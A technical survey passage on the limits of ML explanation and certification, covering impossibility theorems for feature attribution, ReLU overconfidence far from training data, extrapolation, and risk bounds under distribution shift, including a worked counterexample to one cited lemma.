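*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that inferring a model's behavior from SHAP's numbers alone, without a stated range, can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output at x minus the average output over a baseline, which is one or more reference inputs. It is linear if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

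With a single input, completeness alone determines the attribution. In the one-input network, with 0 as the baseline, the attribution at x = 1.5 is f(1.5) − f(0) = 0.5. It is positive, but increasing x lowers the output because the slope there is −1. At x = 2 the attribution is 0, but the output still changes with x. The attribution measures the net change in output between the baseline and the input, which can hide how the output changes near the input.

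The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The feature is continuous near x, and the baseline includes values outside the neighborhood that the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain models with any given behavior near x and simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition when the behavior near x is itself piecewise linear.

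Under these assumptions, for any behavior near x and any attribution value, some possible model has both. A user might apply a rule to the attributions to decide whether the score rises or falls with a feature. The rule's lowest success rate among models where the score rises and its lowest among models where the score falls add up to at most 100%, a total that a coin flip already achieves.

This matters because people do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial study that interpreted attributions near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

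The theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce the awkward models in its proof. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the theorem does not rule this out, but they offer two pieces of evidence against relying on it. They prove that, for a simple family of one-input polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained 10 networks on each of eight standard datasets and used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance. Gradients and LIME did better on some simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

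The theorem does not apply to every explanation. If the user knows that the model is linear, attributions identify it. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature when the changes are small enough. They advise deciding exactly what question needs an answer and then running the model on many altered inputs to answer it.

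A stated range also avoids the theorem's limit, because it adds information that attributions lack. If a surrogate is within 0.1 of the model throughout a box, that rules out every model that differs from the surrogate by more than 0.1 anywhere in the box, but it doesn't restrict how the model behaves outside the box.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a Lean-checked proof of a separate limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones. No ranking of the features can then be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete all at once. Stating the range of inputs where an explanation holds does not solve this problem, because the explanation can be correct throughout that range for one model and wrong for its retrained replacement.

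### Using a stated range

Users can check whether a new input falls inside an explanation's stated range. For a box with 30 features, this takes at most 60 comparisons. If the input is outside, the user knows not to apply the explanation. An auditor with access to the model can also draw fresh points from the box and repeat the 459-point test without trusting whoever supplied the explanation.

Testing the range on real inputs takes far more data. Suppose one in 10,000 of the inputs a system receives falls inside a particular box. An auditor who can only observe inputs as they arrive would need about 4.6 million of them, on average, to collect 459 from the box. But this test would support a stronger claim than the original one, because it would show that the explanation is right for at least 99% of the real inputs in the box, not just 99% of its volume.

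None of the three kinds of range comes with an estimate of how many deployment inputs fall inside it. Havasi and colleagues measured something similar on artificial data made up of five clusters. With two features, the box around an input covered 79% of the points in that input's own cluster. With ten features it covered 32%, still far more than the greedy method's 9%. So even among the inputs most like the one explained, about two-thirds were outside the box and would need their own explanations, each requiring around 88,000 queries.

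## Theorems about inputs far from the training data

A ReLU network produces an output for inputs at any distance from its training data, and some of its behavior far from that data follows from its piecewise linear form alone. Multiplying all the features of an input x by a growing factor α gives points αx on the ray from the origin through x.

The network has finitely many linear regions, all of them convex. A ray that leaves a region can't return to it, because a convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The ray therefore crosses finitely many boundaries, and after the last one it stays in a single unbounded region, where one linear formula gives the network's output for every larger α.

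### Confidence along a ray

Classifiers usually turn their scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class k the probability

e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)).

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. Hein and colleagues proved that it tends to 1 along almost every ray. In the ray's final region, the score of class k at αx is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the gradient of that score. For large α, the class with the largest v_k · x wins. Its lead over another class l is

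α(v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l),

which grows in proportion to α. The confidence equals 1 / (1 + Σ e^(−lead)), where the sum runs over the other classes, so it approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same gradient in any region. Two classes can then tie only if x is exactly perpendicular to the difference between their gradients, which has probability zero for a randomly chosen direction. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating the assumption unless its output is constant.

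The two-input network from the earlier sections, f = 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 3 ReLU(x1 − x2) + 1, shows both the rule and its exceptions. Its confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−|f|)), which is 62% at (1, 0.5). Along the ray through (1, 0), f(t, 0) = −t − 1 once t exceeds 1. At (100, 0), f is −101 and the confidence is about 10⁻⁴⁴ below 1.

Along the ray through (5, 1), however, the score settles at −1 because the ray runs parallel to the decision boundary, and the confidence stays at 73%. This is one of the directions that "almost every" leaves out. Along the ray through (−1, 0), both units are off and the score is always 1, which also gives 73%. Both classes have a gradient of zero in that region, so the theorem's condition fails there. A quarter of all directions end in that region.

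Calibration methods often divide all scores by a constant to lower the confidence. This only moves the effect farther from the data, because the lead still grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centered on the training points. Far from the data, all the bumps fade to zero, and each of the K classes gets probability close to 1/K.

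### Certificates along a ray

Franco and colleagues proved that stability certificates also hold far from the data if the gradients meet the same condition and the certified ball lies inside the ray's final region.

The following argument does not need the second assumption. The winning class's lead over each other class grows in proportion to α, while the lead's Lipschitz constant stays fixed. That constant is finite because the network has finitely many regions. Dividing the lead by the constant gives a certified radius against that class, so the certified radius grows without limit as α increases.

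| Input | Score | Confidence | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 62% | 0.098 |
| (10, 0) | −11 | 99.998% | 2.16 |
| (100, 0) | −101 | 1 − 10⁻⁴⁴ | 19.8 |
| (1,000, 0) | −1,001 | closer still to 1 | 196 |

At (100, 0) the nearest wall is 70 away, so the local formula −x1 + 5 x2 − 1 holds throughout the ball. The exact distance to the nearest change of class is therefore 101/√26 = 19.8. If the training data lie within a few units of the origin, that ball contains no labeled example. An operator who trusted only predictions with a radius above 1 would accept the answer at (100, 0) and reject the one at (1, 0.5).

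A large radius doesn't require high confidence. At (−100, 0) the confidence is 73%, but the nearest input with a negative score is 70.9 away. Franco and colleagues recommend combining verifiers with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs.

### Inputs with a limited range

Both theorems apply only when inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, so a ray may leave the set of valid images before it reaches its final region. If the two-input network accepted only values between 0 and 1, the ray through (1, 0) would stop at that point, where the confidence is 88% and the certified radius is 0.39. Other inputs have no such natural limit. For example, a sensor's readings become 1,000 times larger if it reports millimeters instead of meters.

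Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before a network became 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. After they moved every pixel back into the valid range, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident in at least 98.7% of cases. The theorem doesn't apply inside the valid range, but its construction still led to inputs there on which the networks were unjustifiably confident.

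Networks can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs that were not made by scaling. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant. That constant is often close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier with equally common classes, that prediction would give each class equal probability. Networks are therefore not always highly confident on unfamiliar inputs, although they are on nearly all inputs that are scaled up far enough.

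### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues developed a training method called ACET to lower networks' confidence on unfamiliar images. Half of each training batch is noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing pixels at random, then blurring the result. For each noise image, an attack changes pixels by up to 0.3 to find a version on which the network is highly confident, and training lowers its confidence on that version. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible value is 10%. The middle column shows a simpler method that trains on noise without the attack.

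| Images | Ordinary training | Noise without attack | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (other objects) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Test error was 8.4% with ACET and 8.9% with ordinary training. ACET lowered confidence on noise and house numbers, but not on the photographs of other objects or of classrooms, which look more like the training data. The theorem still applies to these networks, and scaling still produced 99.9% confidence, though the median scaling factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3. After the pixels were returned to the valid range, 3.4% of the scaled noise images had more than 95% confidence, down from 99.9%. For the network trained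 on house numbers, it was still 50.2%.

These results cover only the attacks that Hein and colleagues tried. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) retrained a CIFAR-10 network with ACET, using photographs instead of noise, and attacked it with a larger set of methods. Without an attack, the network's confidence was higher on a random CIFAR-10 image than on a random house number in 99.3% of comparisons. When an attack could change each pixel of the house number by up to 0.01, the figure fell to 4.6%.

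### Provable limits on confidence

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could remove the problem, and researchers have since proved guarantees for several such changes. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) adds simple models of where familiar and unfamiliar data lie. These guarantee low confidence far from the training data, but they are too crude to provide guarantees for unfamiliar images close to it.

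Meinke and colleagues instead add a small second network that estimates the probability q that an input comes from the familiar source. If the classifier gives class k the probability p_k, the final probability is

q · p_k + (1 − q)/K.

The second network's last hidden layer never produces negative values, and its output weights are all negative. So where the hidden values grow along a ray, q tends to 0 and each class's probability tends to 1/K. The proof requires this growth, which occurred in every case the researchers checked.

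A verifier can also bound q over a ball around an unfamiliar image. If q is at most 0.2 throughout the ball and there are ten classes, the confidence is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, whatever the main classifier outputs.

On CIFAR-10, the combined model matched the ordinary network's accuracy of 95.0%. Without an attack, it gave CIFAR-10 images higher confidence than house numbers in 98.3% of comparisons. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, the proven minimum for this figure was 53.3%, while attacks reduced an ordinary network's figure to 0.3%. The guarantee is still weak for practical use. If an operator sets the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, no current method can prove a useful limit on how many attacked images also pass. The method also needs a suitable collection of unfamiliar images for training.

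*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a class for "none of these". Its score is computed from the squares of the last hidden layer's values, with positive weights. Squares grow faster than the linear scores of the other classes, so the extra class eventually has the highest score along almost every ray. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) replaces the single set of weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights. For two classes, confidence far from the data then approaches a limit below 1.

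Many networks already contain a partial remedy in layer normalization, which rescales the values in a layer to a fixed average and spread. Rashid and colleagues point out that the scores computed from these values then stay bounded, so the confidence cannot tend to 1, although it may still be very high.

Certificates can still exist far from the training data when confidence is bounded. When an input is very large, a disturbance of fixed size barely changes the normalized values, so the prediction can be stable over a wide ball even though the scores have stopped growing. With the extra class that Rashid and colleagues add, the stable prediction far from the data is "none of these", which is the answer an operator would want.

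### When linear extrapolation is right

A linear formula that continues forever can be correct if the true rule is also linear. The argument about rays shows that a network eventually becomes linear, but not how soon or with what slope. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show how soon this happens for trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In a given direction, the slope is within ε of its final value once the distance exceeds a constant times 1/ε, where the constant depends on the training data and the direction.

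The theorem assumes squared-error training in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealized setting in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale and learns in infinitely small steps. Experiments with ordinary networks of different depths and widths gave similar results. Straight lines fitted just outside the training range explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions there.

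A network that quickly becomes linear along every ray can't follow a function that keeps curving. In the experiments, networks failed outside the training range on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

Even for a linear rule, the training data must cover enough directions. Suppose the rule is 3x and all the training inputs are positive. The function 3 · max(0, x) fits them perfectly, but at x = −2 it gives 0 instead of −6. For a rule with d input variables, Xu and colleagues prove that 2d examples are enough if they consist of d perpendicular vectors and their opposites. Ordinary linear regression needs only d examples, because a linear model has the same slope on both sides of the origin.

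They also prove that, for random samples, the network's predictions converge to the linear rule everywhere as the sample grows, provided the training distribution covers a connected set that reaches every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to one sign or fixed one at a constant, the errors outside the training range were much larger. They suggest that this may help explain the harm done by misleading correlations, since training images that show camels only in deserts, for example, leave out some combinations of features.

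### Curved rules

Linear pieces can approximate a curve well only if they are short. For x² between a and b, the straight line through the endpoints is too high by (x − a)(b − x), which reaches h²/4 in the middle, where h = b − a. Lowering the line by h²/8 gives the smallest possible maximum error, also h²/8. Halving the width of the pieces therefore cuts this error to a quarter, but pieces of any positive width leave some error.

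Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured how close trained networks come to this limit. The largest error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times the smallest possible for the same number of pieces. In another test, they kept the network at 12 hidden units and increased the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052 while the number of bends rose only from 10 to 12, so the extra data had mainly put the bends in better places.

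Outside the training range, no data show where to put a bend. If the range ends at x = 3 and the last piece has the correct slope of 6, the network continues as 6x − 9. Its error is (x − 3)², which is 9 at x = 6 and 38,809 at x = 200.

The smooth activation GELU, common in transformers, does not avoid this. A single GELU unit flattens in one direction, but a network can diverge in both because its units can grow in opposite directions. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of 64 GELU units on x² between −3 and 3. Of these units, 34 kept growing to the right and 30 to the left, so the network diverged on both sides. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, while the correct value at both points is 40,000. Fourteen of 15 such networks, with widths from 4 to 128, diverged on both sides.

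### Exact rules and bounded errors

Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalizes beyond its training data only if it has the same structure as the true rule, and that only such a model can certify for which distant inputs the data determine the answer. The strongest version of their argument starts from the fact that infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples but disagree elsewhere. A certificate computed on the model can't show which of these rules is true. But if an assumption about the rule's form leaves only one candidate that fits the data, the answers for distant inputs follow exactly. ReLU networks trained on |x| over a range that includes 0 also fit this account. They extrapolate almost perfectly because |x| is piecewise linear and its only bend lies within the training range.

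The main experiment uses the rule sin(x² + y²). The training set has 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, and the test points lie between 2.2 and 4. A search over formulas recovered the rule exactly. Because a sine repeats every 2π, many distant points must have the same value as some point in the training range. At distance 3, for example, x² + y² is 9, and 9 − 2π = 2.72 corresponds to a distance of 1.65. Subtracting 2π gives no such match at distance 2.4, which is closer to the data. Of the test points, 56.3% had a match.

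An ensemble of six neural networks had an average error of 4.43 on the matched points, even though the true values always lie between −1 and 1. The networks disagreed by only about a quarter of that error, so their disagreement gave little warning. Warnings based on distance from the training data were misleading, because the matched points were farther away on average than the others.

The result depends on how much of the recovered formula one accepts. The 56.3% follows from the training values and the period alone, but anyone who trusts the whole formula can compute every distant value. The search also needed sine among its building blocks. Without it, the program returned a wrong formula, and the only sign of the error was a worse fit, which is harder to detect in real measurements because they contain noise. Rocha and colleagues state that their criterion is not a theorem. They would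 give it up if, for example, a fitted approximation exactly matched a rule that isn't piecewise linear on test inputs chosen to make the approximation fail.

Many uses do not need exact answers, however, and a limit on the error requires much weaker assumptions. Suppose the true quantity changes by at most M per unit of distance and the model's output by at most L. If the model's error at a training point x is e, its error at another input z is at most

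e + (L + M) · ‖z − x‖.

This bound requires only a limit on how steep the true rule is, not a formula for it. It is useful near the data but becomes worthless far away. Sometimes a cruder fact is enough to limit the error. In the sine experiment, someone who knew only that the values lie between −1 and 1 could always answer 0 and never be wrong by more than 1.

An architecture can also keep the output from growing without limit. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in fully trained, infinitely wide networks, a single layer normalization bounds the output, averaged over random starting weights, at every input. Without layer normalization, some training sets make this average grow without limit. The proof relies on how training selects the weights. Even with layer normalization, no single bound holds for all weights that fit the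 training data equally well.

Ziomek and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on small proteins to predict a measure of structural similarity, then tested them on larger proteins. Networks with layer normalization explained 50% of the variation, compared with 31% without it. They acknowledge that a bounded answer need not be correct, and that continuing a linear trend would be better for some data.

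*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) computes bounds on the true function, assuming that its derivatives are no more extreme outside the data than inside. The bounds depend on which derivative is limited. Suppose the true function is x² and the data cover −3 to 3, where the slope stays between −6 and 6. If the slope stayed within those limits beyond the data, the value at x = 4 would be between 3 and 15, but it is 16. If the second derivative is assumed to stay between −2 and 2, the value must be between 14 and 16, a range that includes the true value. The data can't show which assumption holds beyond x = 3.

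## Bounds on average error when the inputs shift

A limit on how steeply a model's error can change between inputs also limits how much its average error can change when the population of inputs shifts. The size of the shift is a distance between two probability distributions, P for training and Q for deployment. A model's risk is its average loss under a distribution. Developers can estimate the risk under P from held-out test data, but they need to know the risk under Q.

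### The Wasserstein distance and the basic inequality

The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the average distance that probability mass must move to turn P into Q under the cheapest plan:

W(P, Q) = min E‖X − X′‖.

The minimum is over all ways of pairing an input X drawn from P with an input X′ drawn from Q. The distance is 0.3 if a fault adds 0.3 to every reading of a sensor, and also if it adds 30 to a random 1% of the readings and leaves the rest unchanged.

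Let g(x) be the expected loss at input x, and let G be the Lipschitz constant of g. Every pair in the cheapest plan satisfies

g(X′) ≤ g(X) + G · ‖X′ − X‖.

Averaging over all the pairs gives

risk under Q ≤ risk under P + G · W(P, Q).

No tighter bound that uses only G and W holds for all functions. By a classical duality theorem, for any two distributions there is a function with slope at most G whose average changes by exactly G · W between them.

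### The loss depends on the labels too

G is not the slope of the model. The loss compares the model's output with the right answer, so it changes between inputs if either changes.

Suppose a model always outputs 0, so its slope is zero. The correct label is 0 for inputs left of the origin and 1 for inputs right of it, and the loss is the absolute difference between output and label. If all training inputs are at −0.1 and all deployment inputs are at +0.1, the training risk is 0 and the deployment risk is 1. The inputs have shifted by only 0.2, and this is an ordinary covariate shift because the labeling rule has not changed. Using the model's slope in place of G would give a bound of 0 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.

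*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) makes this substitution. Its Lemma 3.8 assumes covariate shift, a loss whose slope in the prediction is at most one constant, and a model whose slope is at most another. It concludes that the risk rises by at most the product of these constants and the Wasserstein distance. The always-0 model satisfies every assumption but violates the conclusion, so the lemma is false as stated.

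The mistake is in the first step of the proof, which writes the difference in expected loss between x and x′ as

E[ℓ(f(x), Y) − ℓ(f(x′), Y) | X = x].

Both terms use a label Y drawn at x, but the second needs a label drawn at x′. The argument is valid for a different kind of shift, in which each input keeps its label when it moves. One of the paper's worked examples states that condition and is correct under it. However, the main theorem on risk under shift relies on the lemma, as does a later version for models that add up separate functions of each feature. Gokavarapu and colleagues also give an example in which a tiny shift raises the risk from 0 to 1, but they deliberately change the labeling rule, which their covariate-shift assumption forbids.

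*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a much older example with the same structure as the one above. Training points and deployment points alternate along a line, a small distance ξ apart. All the training points have label 0 and all the deployment points have label 1. No point belongs to both groups, so a single labeling rule covers them all and the covariate shift assumption holds. A model that always answers 0 makes no errors on the training points but gets every deployment point wrong, however small ξ is.

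### Repairing the bound

As in the earlier bound on the error at a single new input, the repair is to limit the slope of the true answer (K) as well as the slope of the model (L). If the answer is a number and the loss is its absolute difference from the model's output, capped at 1, then G is at most L + K, and

risk under Q ≤ risk under P + (L + K) · W(P, Q).

With a training risk of 0.02, L = 5 and K = 1, a shift of 0.01 gives a deployment risk of at most 0.02 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.08. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound becomes vacuous at a shift of about 0.163. A shift of 0.2, for example, gives 1.22. In the counterexample, the label changes by 1 over a distance of 0.2, so K is at least 5. With K = 5, the repaired bound is 5 × 0.2 = 1, which equals the deployment risk.

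For classification, K is infinite if inputs of different classes can be arbitrarily close together. If inputs with labels 0 and 1 are always at least r apart, K = 1/r is enough. That gap has to exist among the deployment inputs too, and training data can't confirm that it does. But a program can compute an upper bound on L from the weights.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove a more general bound that keeps the two effects apart. For the absolute loss it is

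risk under Q ≤ risk under P + L · (input shift) + (label shift).

The input shift is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a small extra penalty that makes the optimal plan unique. The label shift is the average difference between the label distributions of the inputs that this plan pairs. For the always-0 model, the first term is 0 and the second is 1. If one labeling rule with slope K applies throughout, the label shift is at most K times the input shift, which gives the repaired bound again. The general version also covers labeling rules that change, as when a new law alters the meaning of a road sign.

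### Maximum and average movement

A local certificate applies to a single input that moves no more than a set distance, but the Wasserstein distance limits only the average movement across inputs. If every input moves by at most ε and keeps its label, each test input that the model classifies correctly and that has a certificate at radius ε will still be classified correctly after it moves. Certified accuracy at ε is therefore a lower bound on deployment accuracy, apart from sampling error in the test set.

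An average movement of 0.01 can mean that every input moved by 0.01, that 1% of inputs moved by 1, or that 0.1% moved by 10. A certificate with a radius of 0.1 covers every input in the first case, but in the other two it doesn't cover the inputs that moved.

Certified accuracy still gives a bound on the average if the moved inputs keep their labels. When the average movement is W, at most a share W/ε of the inputs can move farther than ε, so

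deployment accuracy ≥ certified accuracy at ε − W/ε.

LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141. If inputs move by 0.01 on average, at most 0.01/0.141 = 7.1% of them can move farther than that radius, so deployment accuracy is at least 74.6%. The larger radius of 108/255 gives a lower bound of only 53.4%, because certified accuracy is much lower at that distance.

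Average error can also stay low when the model fails on the cases that matter most. Suppose 0.1% of a million deployment inputs, perhaps every photograph taken in heavy fog, move a distance of 10. The model may be wrong on all 1,000 of them while average accuracy falls by a tenth of a percentage point.

### Certified accuracy under image transformations

Many harmless changes to an image produce a very large pixel distance. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) instead measures the distance between two images by the settings of the transformation that turns one into the other. For a color shift, each color channel is multiplied by two raised to the power of its setting, so doubling the red in an image moves it a distance of at most 1. The distance is infinite if no setting turns one image into the other or if their labels differ. Any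 shift of finite size therefore keeps every label, which rules out the counterexample.

Their method also needs no limit on the model's slope, which they note becomes extremely large for deep networks. It applies a random transformation to each image before the model classifies it, so an image and its shifted version produce overlapping distributions of randomized images. The chance of a correct answer can differ between the two by at most the part that does not overlap. As an image moves farther, that part grows at a constant or falling rate, so the worst case for a given average movement is that every image moves by the same amount.

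| Transformation | Random change before each prediction | Largest loss of accuracy at average shift ε |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | Rotation of all hues by a random angle | 0 |
| Color balance | Keep one random color channel and rescale it | 0 |
| Color balance | Gaussian change with standard deviation σ | erf(ε / (2√2 σ)) |
| Brightness and saturation | Uniform change between 0 and a | ε / a, up to 1 |

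The first two entries are zero because the random change erases the shift. Rotating all hues by a uniformly random angle gives the same distribution of images whatever the original rotation was. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues certified an accuracy of 87.9% under any hue shift and 87.1% under any color shift, each with 99.9% confidence. For the Gaussian method, the guarantee weakens as the shift grows. An average color shift of 1 lowers accuracy by at most 4.0 percentage points at σ = 10, but by up to 47 points at σ = 0.8. However, more noise can lower the accuracy from which this loss is subtracted.

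Computing a certificate for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples. The model needs only one randomized copy of each image, whereas ordinary randomized smoothing takes a vote among many. But individual predictions have no guarantee, and the same photograph may get different labels on different runs.

The theorem also covers attackers who change some images more than others. An attacker can skip images that the model already gets wrong, or that would need a large change to cause an error, and concentrate on the rest. With Gaussian noise on the pixels, ε is the average ℓ2 size of the attacker's changes. At σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, accuracy falls by at most 8.0 points, however the attacker distributes the changes across images.

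All of these guarantees require someone to specify the transformation in advance. A hue shift here rotates the hue of every pixel in an image by the same amount, unlike the change caused by a sunset or a colored streetlight. Kumar and colleagues concede that their distances may not suit more complicated changes, and they leave weather and facial expressions to later work.

### Estimating the size of the shift

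When no formula describes the shift, an operator has to estimate its size from samples. This is easy in one dimension. With equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, the operator sorts both lists, pairs them in order and averages the absolute differences.

In many dimensions, the same calculation gives a large distance even when the two distributions are identical. Two independent draws from a standard normal distribution in 70 dimensions are typically about 11.8 apart, and even the best pairing of two large samples leaves most paired points far apart. Chen and Xia cite a result that this upward bias shrinks only as fast as N^(−1/d) for N samples in d dimensions. Halving it therefore takes 2^d times as much data, which is about 1,000 times as much in 10 dimensions, about a million times in 20, and more than 10⁹²⁴ times for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

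Chen and Xia reduce the bias by splitting both samples in half. Any distance between two halves of the same sample comes from sampling alone. They average the squared distances between training and deployment halves, subtract the average squared distance between halves of the same sample, and take the square root. In tests with 70-dimensional normal distributions that differed only in their means, this estimate stayed close to the true distance, while the ordinary estimate was far too high.

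On average, though, the ordinary estimate is too high, which is the safer error for a certificate. Overestimating the shift makes the risk bound loose, whereas underestimating it can make the bound false. Chen and Xia prove that large errors in their estimate become exponentially unlikely once the samples are large enough, but they don't say how large the samples must be. Gokavarapu and colleagues also leave the problem open, because known guarantees for estimating the distance depend on the dimension.

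Another option is to measure the shift in the features that a network computes in its last hidden layer. Chen and Xia do this for two image tasks, with 128 and 2,048 features. The only slope that then enters the bound is that of the final linear layer. But if the network gives two images the same features, the distance between them is zero even when their labels differ, so the label-shift term has to account for the difference in labels.

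Estimating that term requires labels from deployment, and an operator who has those labels can measure the deployment error directly, so the bound is mainly useful for diagnosis. In one experiment, Chen and Xia trained a network on 60 families of enzymes to predict the temperature at which an enzyme loses its structure, and tested it on 120 other families. The estimated bound followed the measured error closely, and its two terms suggested that the failures came mostly from a difference in how features relate to temperature rather than from unfamiliar feature values.

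### Deployment inputs without labels

Usually an operator has plenty of deployment inputs but no labels for them. The classical result for this situation comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any classifier h from a chosen family, they prove that

deployment error ≤ training error + D/2 + λ.

Here "training error" means the error rate under the training distribution. D measures how much the training and deployment inputs differ. It is twice the largest change, from training to deployment, in how often any two classifiers from the family disagree. λ is the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

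The proof compares h with the classifier h* that achieves λ. In deployment, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most D/2 higher than in training, where the two disagree only when at least one is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

Unlabeled samples are enough to estimate D, with a correction for sampling error that depends on the family's VC dimension, a measure of how many labelings it can produce. With a million inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the correction is about 0.07 for a VC dimension of 10 and 0.68 for a VC dimension of 1,000, which alone makes the bound nearly useless. Unlabeled inputs are not enough to estimate λ, however many there are, because it depends on the deployment labels.

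In the 2010 paper with the alternating points, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem. They consider learners that receive labeled training inputs and unlabeled deployment inputs. Covariate shift with a small D does not guarantee success, and neither does covariate shift with a small λ. In both cases, for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a learning task on which the learner's error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

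The proof uses two labeling rules that agree on every training input and disagree on every deployment input. The learner cannot distinguish the rules from its training data, and its deployment error rates under the two add to 1. A small D and a small λ together are sufficient, with or without covariate shift. Limiting the slope of the true answer to K also excludes the alternating points, since their labels change by 1 over a distance of ξ, but this is also an assumption about unseen labels.

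A common remedy gives more weight to the training examples that look most like deployment inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues construct two problems with the same training data and the same unlabeled deployment inputs. In one, reweighting lowers the deployment error from 1 to nearly 0. In the other, where the deployment labels are reversed, it raises the error from 0 to nearly 1. An operator without deployment labels cannot tell which problem they have.

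More data helps only under further assumptions, and even then may not help much. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. It also describes settings in which most of those samples can be unlabeled, which makes them much cheaper to collect.

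### Learners that test for shift or abstain

A learner can avoid some of these failures if it is allowed to abstain. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from the hardness results that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assuming some structure or letting the learner abstain on some inputs.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, study learners that receive labeled training examples and unlabeled deployment inputs, then either reject the whole deployment set or accept it and return a model. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

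- If the learner accepts, the model's deployment error is at most the lowest training error in the chosen class of networks, plus λ, plus a tolerance ε.
- If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

The learner can reject a harmless shift. Acceptance does not rule out a change in the labels, because λ remains in the guarantee.

The test compares how a set of computed features vary together in the training and deployment samples. If the patterns match closely enough, low error on the training inputs implies low error on the deployment inputs. The method makes no assumption about the distribution of deployment inputs, but it restricts the training distribution and the size of the labels.

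For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded training inputs, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs and in 1/ε. For a single ReLU unit, it contains a factor of 2^(O(1/ε)). If the constant in the exponent were 1, that factor would be about 1,000 at ε = 0.1 and 10³⁰ at ε = 0.01. The algorithm also trains its own model, a form of polynomial regression, so it does not certify an existing network.

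If only some deployment inputs are unfamiliar, rejecting the whole set discards familiar inputs unnecessarily. In PQ learning, the learner decides whether to reject each input separately. It may reject at most a share ε of inputs from the training distribution, and at most a share ε of deployment inputs may be both accepted and misclassified. If 90% of deployment inputs come from the training distribution and the other 10% do not, the learner rejects at most 10% plus 0.9ε of all deployment inputs. If none come from the training distribution, it may reject them all.

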